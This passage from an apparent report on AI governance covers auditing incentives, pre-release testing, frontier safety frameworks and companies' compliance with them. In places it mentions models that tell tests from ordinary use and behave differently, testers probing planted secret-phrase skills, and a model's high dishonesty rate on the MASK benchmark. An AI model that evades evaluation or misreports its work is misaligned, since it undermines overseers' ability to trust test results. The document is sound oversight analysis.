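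The obvious remedy is to make the developer report every attempt. With these error rates, one failure and one pass cancel out, leaving the risk at the original 20 percent. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm would not want to release such a model. The developer gains from hiding the failure only if it bears less than 8 percent of the harm, because it would then accept a risk above 20 percent. A developer may also have an innocent reason to retry, such as a crash in the testing software or safeguards added after a failure. The judge still needs to know about the failure to tell a successful repair from a lucky second attempt.

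### Who can ask for more evidence

Real testing seldom has a fixed length. A developer collects evidence gradually and decides when to stop. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) model this as a game between two parties. An informer, such as a drug company, pays for research and gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. An evaluator, such as a regulator or the patients, gains from approval if the product is good and loses if it is bad. Both see the results as they arrive and update their estimate of how likely the product is to be good. Research stops when this estimate rises to the level the evaluator requires for approval, or falls so low that the informer gives up.

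The evaluator has a break-even point, which is the release rule turned round. A judge who tolerates a 2.0 percent chance of harm must be 98.0 percent sure that the model is safe. Henry and Ottaviani then compare three arrangements:

- Under informer authority, the informer may apply for approval once, and the evaluator must accept or reject on the evidence presented.
- With no commitment, the evaluator may ask for more research whenever the evidence seems too thin.
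- Under evaluator commitment, the evaluator announces a standard before the research begins and cannot change it later.

Under informer authority, the informer stops as soon as the evidence reaches the evaluator's break-even point. Suppose research costs nothing and takes no time. By Henry and Ottaviani's formula for this case, a developer facing the judge who counts everything could get 816 of the 1,000 models approved: all 800 safe ones and 16 unsafe ones. The risk among the approved models is 2.0 percent. The safe models bring a benefit of 800 and the unsafe ones do harm of 16 times 50, which is also 800, so the judge is no better off than if it had rejected every model. In either of the other arrangements, research would continue until everyone knew which models were safe, and the judge would approve only those 800.

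When research is costly, however, an evaluator that can always ask for more, and doesn't pay for it, sets a high standard. Approval then takes longer and costs the informer more, so the informer gives up sooner after disappointing early results, and some good products are never released. An evaluator that can bind itself does better by promising a somewhat lower standard, because the informer will then persist for longer. The informer gains too. But once the informer has done the required research, the evaluator will be tempted to break its promise and ask for more.

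This is one argument for telling developers in advance what a model must pass. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in 2026 that under the White House's vetting of frontier models nobody knew what would make a model safe enough to release. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the White House would be a judge who has made no commitment. Developers facing such a judge may give up on models that further testing would have cleared.

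But a fixed standard may not be the best promise. Henry and Ottaviani describe an extension by McClellan in which the evaluator keeps its standard while the evidence looks good, and lowers it in steps when bad results would otherwise make the informer quit. The standard never drops below the evaluator's break-even point. To an outsider this would look like a regulator giving way to industry, so an evaluator that planned to do it would need to publish the schedule beforehand.

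In Henry and Ottaviani's model, informer authority lets through the most bad products and rejects the fewest good ones, and an evaluator without commitment does the opposite. When research and delay cost very little, a committed evaluator gives the two parties the highest combined payoff. Once either cost is high enough, informer authority does better, because the evaluator ignores the informer's expenses and profits and so demands too much evidence.

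Under informer authority the evaluator still has a veto, so this result does not support letting AI developers judge their own models. In this theoretical model, an informer that could approve its own product would do no research, because it earns the same from a bad product as from a good one. The total also covers only two parties. That is reasonable for a medicine whose risks fall on the patients who take it, but an AI model that helps a customer attack a hospital's computers harms people who never agreed to the risk. The result applies to AI only if whoever holds the veto counts the harm to these people.

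The model also relies on the evaluator knowing how much research took place. Henry and Ottaviani note that the outcomes would be the same if the informer saw the results privately and chose which to disclose, as long as the evaluator could observe how long the research lasted. A judge who knows that a developer ran three tests but receives only one report can guess how the other two went. Real judges may not guess correctly, however. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment in which people playing researchers could manipulate the choice of a sample to win approval. They behaved much as theory predicted and benefited from the manipulation, but the people playing evaluators departed significantly from the predictions. Giving the judge a complete log of test runs is therefore safer than relying on the judge to be suspicious enough about missing results.

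### Approval by a regulator

Henry and Ottaviani recount how American drug law moved through roughly these arrangements in turn. In the early twentieth century, companies could sell a drug when they liked, and doctors and patients decided whether to use it. After about 106 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that contained a toxic solvent, Congress passed a law in 1938 requiring companies to give safety data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a drug. The agency gradually gained the power to ask for more. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, further amendments let the agency set standards before research started.

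*Certified Safe* (2024) calls a system of this type approval regulation. Under this system, a firm may not sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has explicitly approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The report argues for seriously considering such a system for frontier AI, but doesn't propose starting at once. It lists seven steps it considers necessary to make approval workable and treats three as urgent.

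Requiring approval gives the developer a reason to pay for the second test that it would otherwise skip, just as a drug company can sell nothing until it has produced the evidence. In the example above, the developer accepts too much risk because it bears only 5 of the 50 units of harm. A fine could also correct this, but it would have to be 45 times the benefit of a safe release, or 90 times if the authorities caught only half of the unsafe releases. Actual fines may be much too small. In the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak write that rich technology firms often treat regulatory fines as a line in the annual budget.

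The drawback is that the decision passes to the official. If the evidence leaves a 1.5 percent chance of harm, the official in the example withholds the model, although a judge who counted everything would release it. People may not notice the loss, because they don't see what they would have gained. An advocate of approval could reply that the developer's error is far larger than the official's, and that a legislature can instruct an official to count benefits but can't easily make a company count harm to strangers. That reply depends on the numbers chosen. With a harm of 2 instead of 50, the judge who counts everything would accept a risk of 33 percent, and an official who halves the benefit would accept only 20 percent.

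Approval also requires a fixed product. A pill stays the same after approval, but developers often change their models and customers connect them to new tools. Requiring new tests after every change might prevent useful repairs, but a regulator that never retested would soon be vouching for a system it had not examined. The AI Now Institute itself presented the FDA as a source of lessons, not a road map for AI.

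### Auditors in Gujarat

So far the tester has reported honestly, apart from leaving out failures. In many industries the firm under inspection chooses and pays the inspector, who may lose the work for reporting bad news. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the inspector (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

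Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Under the usual system, the plant hires a certified private auditor. Auditors must be recertified every two years, may not audit the same plant more than three years running, and can lose their licence for a false report. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when an honest one would have cost roughly 40,000 at the textile plants that made up most of the sample. Some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

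Duflo and colleagues worked with the state pollution board on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report contained. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

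Towards the end of the experiment, the engineers also visited plants under the old system, where the auditors were not expecting them. The auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, with 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59 percent over the limit.

Across all the pollutants, 44 percent of the engineers' readings at these plants broke the limit, and the auditors overstated the share that complied by 29 percentage points. In net terms, they passed about two violations in three. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and only about one violation in seven passed. The earlier example assumed that 10 percent of unsafe models passed. If two-thirds passed instead, the chance that an approved model is unsafe would be about 16 percent, compared with a little under 4 percent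 if one-seventh passed.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the pool was paying. So the improvement came from the same firms telling more of the truth when lying no longer helped them get hired, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Auditors in the new system were still not fully truthful, placing 39 percent of the particle readings just under the limit, where the engineers found 14 percent.

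Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The drop was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 percent where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, so only the heaviest polluters had much reason to fear an accurate report.

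### Selection, payment and rechecking

The new system in Gujarat combined several changes, and the experiment had too few plants to test each one separately. But selection, payment and rechecking address different problems, and each could fail without the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even if a central pool paid the fees. If auditors were paid more but not rechecked, they could keep the extra money or share it with their clients. And if randomly assigned auditors were paid less than the measurements cost, they would have a strong incentive to make up the results.

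There is some evidence on individual parts. Reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. The researchers did not randomize the timing, so something else might have changed then, but the rise interrupted a steady decline and is hard to explain otherwise. Tentative evidence also suggests that a recent recheck made auditors more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realized that engineers might recheck those plants too.

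Bond ratings provide evidence on the effect of payment alone. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and a better grade lets the borrower pay less interest. Investors once paid for these grades. Moody's began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies graded many of the same bonds, with issuers paying Moody's and investors paying S&P.

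Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's grades for corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bond a higher grade than S&P did. The difference disappeared after S&P also began charging issuers in 1974. Moody's did not change its system that year, so its grades show what would probably have happened to S&P's anyway. S&P's grades rose by an average of about 20 percent of one rating category. Only bonds with a stronger potential conflict of interest, such as those that probably brought in larger fees, received higher grades.

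The effect is modest, and a higher grade is not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the same change differently. It finds that after agencies switched to charging issuers, they became more accurate and timely at predicting default relative to agencies that charged investors, and their more optimistic grades went with higher future profits. The paper proposes that this is because a contract with the issuer gives the agency private information. Both accounts could be partly true, since an agency may learn more from a client and also grade it too generously.

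This matters for AI because an outside tester often needs the developer's help. A tester with a contract may get early access to the model, versions without refusal training and conversations with the engineers, while a tester without one might get only what any customer gets. Cutting the financial tie could therefore make the tester more honest but less well informed. However, a law or binding agreement could require the developer to provide access while a central pool paid for the testing.

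Changing the payer can also replace one bias with another. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that raters paid by investors are likely to lean towards what those investors prefer, although scrutiny by sophisticated investors reduced the bias. An AI tester funded entirely by campaigners for a moratorium, or by a government eager to beat a foreign rival, would have a similar problem. In Gujarat the fee came from a pool and did not depend on whether the results were good or bad, which is a stronger protection than finding a different client.

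### From smokestacks to AI models

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other industries or countries. But they think all markets for outside auditing share the underlying conflict of interest, and in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor. An AI developer that picks its testers and can decline to renew their contracts has the same power over them as a textile mill in Surat has over its auditor. A tester can favor the developer without inventing results, by choosing easier questions, stopping its search sooner or describing an ambiguous finding gently.

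Paying testers from a shared pool would be fairly easy to adopt for AI. Developers could contribute according to their size, and someone else could fix each fee before the work starts. Random assignment would be harder, because only a few organizations may be able to test a frontier model for a given danger, and each needs time to learn how the model and its tools behave. Gujarat, by contrast, had dozens of certified audit firms that could all measure the same pollutants. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may work better where an auditor must spend heavily to learn about a client. For AI, this might mean assigning a tester to one developer for a few years and then replacing it with another tester, with the developer having no say in either decision.

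How well a recheck works depends most on what the tester measures. The amount of soot in a chimney has a true value, so if two teams measure it in the same place with the same equipment ten days apart, a large difference suggests that one of them was careless or lying. An AI test is easier to repeat in one respect, because a developer can save an exact copy of the model and a second team can put the same questions to it. That recheck would expose invented scores and unreported retries.

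A recheck would not show whether the questions measured the danger. Two honest teams may agree that a model scored low and both be wrong to conclude that it couldn't help someone make a weapon. Nobody can run Karnofsky's ideal experiment to settle the matter. Paying testers for agreeing with a recheck could therefore reward them for missing the same things it missed.

Shared blind spots also weaken the earlier argument for a second test, which assumed that the two tests' errors were independent. Suppose 10 of the 20 unsafe models that pass the first test have a danger that no test of this type can detect. All 10 will also pass the second test. The risk after two passes is then about 1.6 percent instead of 0.3 percent, which is low enough for the judge who counts everything but not for the official. A second team is more useful if it uses different methods from the first, although the results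 will be harder to compare. Nobody can measure equivalents of the 90 and 10 percent figures for AI either, because nobody has a large collection of frontier models already known to be safe or dangerous on which to check a test's errors.

The subject of a test can also distort the result. In Gujarat, auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters on the day and switch them off afterwards. An AI developer could similarly submit a version with stronger safeguards than the one it sells. A model might also behave differently by itself if it could tell a test from ordinary use. Unannounced checks on the version customers receive would stop a developer from substituting a safer one, but the model might still detect the test.

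One way to supply the missing true value would be to create it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which a monitor's employer randomly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports the change. They considered rechecks a good substitute because pollution varies enough by itself. The original idea may be more useful in AI testing. A regulator could have a copy of a model trained to perform a harmless but unusual task only after a secret phrase, give it to testers among other models, and count how many testers find the hidden skill. The count would measure how well testers search, but it would be a poor guide to dangers that arise unintentionally in training if those are harder to find than planted skills.

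## What companies' written commitments require, and whether they were kept

Under most written commitments on frontier AI, the developer chooses and pays any auditors. In Gujarat, auditors became more truthful once the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them. The AI developer also sets the threshold, runs or buys the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the commitment, so an outsider who wants to hold it to that commitment has little to rely on except the wording.

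### Promises made to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made the first joint commitments, a set of eight voluntary promises to the White House. They agreed to have people inside and outside the company test new models before release, to protect unreleased weights, and to publish a report on each significant new model covering its abilities, limits and safety tests. The commitments set no threshold and named no test result that would prevent a release, so a company that found a dangerous capability and reported it honestly could arguably still release the model without breaking them.

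Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and METR counts four more that joined later. Each company agreed to publish a framework that sets thresholds for intolerable risk and explains how the company will keep risk below them. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the thresholds. Each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them.

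It is easiest to check whether the companies published frameworks at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, found that twelve had. Six signatories had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published a framework.

### When five companies would stop

The table below compares the frameworks of five leading developers as they stood in late 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its version.

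| Company | When development or release stops | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It pauses training of more capable models if it cannot provide the required safeguards | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer |
| OpenAI | It releases nothing above a "High" threshold without sufficient safeguards, and will "halt further development" at a "Critical" one | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group; the board may reverse a decision |
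| Google DeepMind | It reviews the case for safety when a model reaches a critical capability level, but makes no firm promise to halt development | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Meta | It stops development if a model reaches the critical threshold "and cannot be mitigated" | A leadership team |
| xAI | It "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable" | Not clearly set out |

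OpenAI's commitments are the most specific about timing. Its lower threshold restricts release, and its higher one, Critical, requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. OpenAI concluded in 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, so its duties applied inside the company too. Meta promises to stop only if it finds that no mitigation works. xAI promises very little, because it wrote only that it "may" act, even after it has judged a risk unjustifiable.

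The executives responsible for revenue usually also make the final decisions under these commitments. OpenAI's leadership is responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks", and can make them without the internal safety group. A board committee can demand information, and the board can overrule the leadership. Google DeepMind named three internal councils in the second version of its framework. In the third, it replaced them with the "appropriate governance function", so readers can no longer tell who would have to agree.

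A rival's release can weaken these promises. A model crosses Meta's threshold only if it "would uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta lists, so once a competitor sells a model that could do the same, Meta's promise may never apply. OpenAI avoids this problem for biological weapons by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, so later releases don't change the baseline.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind let a rival's actions change what their own commitments require. If another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own requirements, though it has said it would announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. In its 2025 text, Anthropic reasoned that in such a case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", so it might lower its safeguards. It would also have to acknowledge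 the overall danger and make a case to the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind added a clause of this type in the third version of its policy, in 2025.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends this kind of flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds would put a careful developer at a disadvantage. But as Stelling and colleagues point out, when companies' standards depend on each other, they can all fall together. The first developer to release might have tested badly and honestly believed that its model was below the threshold, but its mistake would still give three competitors a reason to relax their standards.

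### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first framework of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, sets of precautions that became stricter as models became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In the policy, Anthropic envisaged substantially loosening these restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was close.

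Anthropic's promise to pause stayed in its policy for almost two and a half years, but the company changed much of the policy around it. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how each part changed.

Anthropic changed its tests most in October 2024, when it stopped specifying evaluations in advance and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It dropped the sixfold safety margin that Karnofsky had cited as an example, because the science of evaluation could not support a precise figure. It also lengthened one testing interval from three months to six. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, previously a threshold for stronger safeguards, became a "checkpoint" that prompted further evaluation.

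In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In May it narrowed the range of attackers that its third-level security standard had to protect against. The only insiders excluded had been highly sophisticated ones working for a hostile state, but the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic put the standard into effect for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4.

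Anthropic gave a reason for each of these changes, and several of the reasons are sensible. It argued, for example, that the biological danger in question came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen because someone found a trick to defeat the safeguards than because an employee stole the model. But the promise to pause depended on thresholds, tests and safeguards that Anthropic could revise, so a reader in 2023 who took the promise as fixed would have been wrong about when it applied.

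### Delay that depends on a lead

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause regardless of what others do. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that any developer whose model could replace scarce weapons experts make a strong argument that neither using nor stealing the model would make attackers much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, study the most worrying routes to such weapons and advise policymakers. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

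Three commitments in an appendix depend on competitors. In the July 2026 version, they work as follows:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
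- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to develop one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, without necessarily delaying anything.

The second commitment closely resembles the reciprocal promise in the two-lab game. It can restrain Anthropic only when all the relevant competitors are already careful. The first can restrain Anthropic even if no competitor holds back, but only while Anthropic has a significant lead. The policy does not quantify that lead, and Anthropic judges whether it has one.

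Both commitments to delay also apply to a narrower group of models than the old promise did. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it reaches the threshold for automated AI research. It does so if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress is doubling for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that a model would not meet the second test if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. A model that could help design a new biological weapon but did not reach this threshold would not trigger either commitment, however far ahead Anthropic was.

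The clause about a lead may seldom apply. As Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the leading American companies as often only a few months apart. With so small a gap, Anthropic would find it hard to get clear evidence that nobody else would "soon" have a comparable model. Amodei made the remark when Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, a step he presented as voluntary. The policy allows this, since Anthropic clarified in an April 2026 revision that it may pause whenever it thinks that is right.

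Other duties replaced the old promise. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar dangers. The company must obtain an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers may publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release.

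Anthropic also sets itself safety goals and grades its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal to build, by January 2027, an internal method for getting past its biological-weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find such weaknesses. The company reported success in October 2026. Anthropic calls such goals "not hard commitments", and missing one would not hold back a model's release.

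### The case for dropping the promise to pause

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder, chief scientist and responsible scaling officer, gave his reasons in an interview for Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). He said the company had hoped its promise might lead to an international treaty or legislation, but "that hasn't materialized as of yet". He argued that if Anthropic stopped training frontier models while others continued, it would no longer be able to do safety research on them and would have no credibility when it spoke about risk. The policy adds that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

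Whether one company's pause achieves anything depends partly on the type of danger. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, a second, equally capable model may add little risk. But if two labs each have an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of their model, the chance of at least one failure is 9.75 percent, and it falls to 5 percent if one lab stops. Kaplan's argument is therefore stronger for misuse than for loss of control, unless the lab that continues would become more dangerous without its competitor.

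Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, argued instead that the old commitments created pressure to understate models' capabilities in internal risk assessments and did little to improve safety. He also thought the goals were too ambitious to motivate people well, and compared them to aiming for the world record in a five-kilometre race instead of a personal best.

Such pressure could affect close decisions like one that Anthropic reported two weeks before the change. Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. This decision had large commercial consequences and the company's own executives had the final say, though the note does not show that anyone distorted a result.

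Anthropic responded to this pressure mainly by making an unwelcome finding less disruptive to the company. Reports may be more candid as a result, because staff can describe a serious danger without shutting down the company's main project, but a candid report also has less effect. Some of the pressure remains, since a finding that a model is highly capable can still lead to outside review and, if Anthropic is clearly ahead, a delay.

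Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, accepted that Anthropic's reasoning made sense on its own terms. But he objected that the company had abandoned the clear principle that nobody should build what they cannot confidently make safe. He called its repeated use of "cannot" a word game, because the company could pause and was choosing not to promise to. He concluded that voluntary commitments would not work, and hoped the failure would strengthen the case for rules that companies can't discard.

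In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky disputes part of the premise, pointing out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He admits that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself to its commitments. He is right about the text, but his defence also confirms that the original promise could guarantee little. A rival trying to predict whether Anthropic would wait had to consider whether the board would change the policy first.

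### How studies grade the texts

In December 2025, METR checked which common elements each of the twelve published frameworks contained. It found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework had neither. Magic and NVIDIA had conditions only for halting development, while Amazon, Naver and xAI had them only for halting deployment.

Stelling and colleagues measured how strong the promises were by scoring each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored the fourth, and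 two more checked the scores for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 percent, and OpenAI scored 33. Meta scored 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16, and the median was 18. Anthropic's score is for its 2025 policy, before it removed the promise to pause. A company that copied the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54 percent, which suggests that much of the weakness comes from choices that other companies had avoided.

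One criterion is whether a company would pause development if it could not meet its own standard for safeguards. The highest score was 50 percent, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI received. Five others got 25 percent, Google DeepMind and Naver got 10, and Cohere got 0. OpenAI lost marks because it did not address withdrawing models already in use, and Meta lost marks because its threshold depends on what existing technology can do.

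The two studies differ on some of the same texts. METR lists Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting development and leaves out xAI, yet Stelling and colleagues score xAI far higher than Google DeepMind on this point. They give xAI credit for a clause about shutting down a system, which METR may have counted as halting deployment only. A 10 percent score is also compatible with METR's finding, since a low score can reflect a weak condition rather than none. Differences of one step on the scale warrant caution, especially as SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third.

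Scoring companies' policies repeatedly shows changes in wording that a company might not advertise. xAI's February 2025 draft committed it to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in August the company said only that it "may" give outsiders certain documents. Google DeepMind had given research moving at twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of one threshold, but replaced this with research "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Neither company clearly explained its changes. Anthropic weakened its commitments more, but published its reasons at length.

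Grades for written commitments don't measure what companies do. A developer may take more precautions than it publishes, perhaps because its lawyers worry about liability, or it may publish a strong promise and ignore it. Companies also get credit for having a process, whether or not it works. A precise threshold can still be too high to catch a dangerous model. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best text came from a company outside the five frontier developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with weaker models may find ambitious promises easier to write because they feel less pressure to carry them out.

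### Promises kept and broken

There is less evidence on compliance. The broadest assessment, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. The companies did worst on protecting unreleased model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of such protection, and a company might have good reasons not to describe its security in detail.

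Anthropic reviewed its own record after the first year of its policy. It reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, changed its autonomy tests without a policy update that might have been required, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed one set of tests around the sixfold margin. It judged the danger from all four to be minimal.

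No other developer discussed here appears to have published a comparable list of its own lapses, so Anthropic deserves some credit. But after two of the four lapses it relaxed the rule, lengthening the testing interval from three months to six and dropping the sixfold margin. Both changes may have been improvements, since rushing makes tests worse and nobody could calculate the margin reliably. Even so, they show that a company that judges its own compliance can resolve a breach by changing the commitment.

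xAI's record raises harder questions. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers report test results, although it had committed itself to sharing such results. Stelling and colleagues add that the draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them, and that the final framework, published the following month, no longer included them. Because the thresholds were in a draft, xAI could say that it had never been bound by them.

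The final framework did include a numerical limit for honesty. To be deployed, a model had to have a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model takes to be true and then pressures it to say something else. Later in August, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a reported rate of 71.9 percent. xAI said the model was for coding and that it did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant.

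This explanation has some merit, because the questions in MASK are not about programming. But honesty matters in a coding tool too, since a programmer needs to know whether the tool really ran the tests it reports as passed. The release broke the limit within weeks unless the limit covered only general assistants, and in that case xAI should have said so before the result came in.

The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was also about what the company's commitments covered. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days, but did not publish a model card until mid-April or a fuller report until the end of that month. Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul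 commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that the model had been through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers.

It is hard to tell from the Seoul text who was right. The signatories promised to be open about how they carry out their commitments, but the text sets no deadline for a model card. The White House commitment is more specific and calls for reports on all significant new public releases. Free access for anybody with an account looks like a public release, whatever the company calls it. But Google did publish the report, and the wording doesn't require it to come out on the same day as the model. The delay defeated the report's main purpose, since millions of people could use the model before outsiders could read about its tests, but it is less clearly a breach than a score of 71.9 against a limit of 50.

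This comparison also shows how a precise promise can put a company at a disadvantage. People can accuse xAI of exceeding its limit because xAI wrote down a number and the result is known. A company that had promised only an "acceptable" level of honesty could have released the same model without breaking any commitment. Unless somebody penalises vague wording, developers may learn from such accusations to avoid numbers.

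### When a published framework becomes a legal duty

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, gives some of these documents legal weight. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, and it must cover internal use as well as release. The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time the model is deployed, so a late report like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro could now break the law.

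The law lets developers choose their own thresholds but requires them to follow what they have written, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. This could discourage careless promises, but also ambitious ones, because a vague framework is easier to follow. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. A $1 million fine would also be small for the largest developers.

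A company may still rewrite its framework. SB 53 requires it to review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public might therefore not see the new terms until after the company has released a model that the old terms would have blocked. Anthropic has a stricter rule and promises to publish a revised policy on or before the day it takes effect.

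The European Union specifies in more detail what a company's framework must contain. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, which they can show they meet by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. They may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable. The company makes that judgment itself, but must give its framework and reasoning to the EU's AI Office. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still applies to both, but a company that has not signed must show in some other way that it complies.

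Signatories may revise their frameworks too. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that marks which clauses come from the code and which from SB 53, includes a review at least once a year and a log of changes. It also has a provision, much like a company's escape clause, that requires strong security for a model's weights only if the model is at least as capable as some model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one, but it means that one developer's release of a powerful open model can remove another's legal duty to provide strong security for weaker models.

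A company can also put its legally enforceable commitments in a different document from its well-known safety policy. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and its Responsible Scaling Policy now states that the company will address legal requirements in other documents where they differ from the policy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised the compliance framework as a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal deployment, in an exchange with Amodei that Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticisms with examples of steps Anthropic had taken for safety despite the drawbacks for the company, including its support for California's SB 53. It is unsettled whether Anthropic would violate that law if it broke its Responsible Scaling Policy but followed the compliance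 framework.

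## Cases of releases withheld and training suspended

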